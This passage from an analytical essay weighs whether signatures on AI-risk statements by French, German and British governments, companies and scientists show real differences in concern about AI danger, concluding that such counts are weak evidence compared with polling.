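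A scientist who signs a warning puts a personal reputation behind a belief, but a government's signature is negotiated, and the host, the wording and relations with Washington can all matter more than what its ministers think of the danger. France signed the text it hosted in November but not the one from Helsinki in September, while Germany did the opposite. A simple count would give each of them one out of two and Britain zero, although British scientists signed the extinction statement far more often than French scientists did. Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026) reported after the Paris meeting that Britain wanted to take international AI standards to the G20 in 2027, so its missing signatures are weak evidence of indifference.

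Companies' signatures need the same caution. Mistral signed the Paris Call nine months after Mensch, its chief executive, dismissed many of the warnings. He may have changed his mind, or Mistral may have signed because the commitments are modest and the invitation came from the French president.

### The same test for Germany

At first sight, a comparison with Germany suggests that French AI scientists are unusually relaxed compared with their own public. Germans were clearly less likely than the French to see at least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity, yet more than twice as many AI scientists in Germany signed the extinction statement.

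But that contrast depends on five researchers in Aachen and Freiburg, and it nearly disappears in the Red Lines call, which about 17 French and 18 German academics signed. Adding Sifakis, Jouzel and Devillers from the front page would put France slightly ahead. The signatures are therefore not good evidence that French scientists doubt the danger more than German scientists do. Only Britain stands out, and only on the extinction statement.

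The lists also don't establish that either country has a gap between its public and its experts. The pollster put a question to everyone in the sample, while scientists signed only if they heard of a text, agreed with its wording and decided to act. Measuring a gap would require asking a few hundred AI researchers in each country the poll's extinction question.
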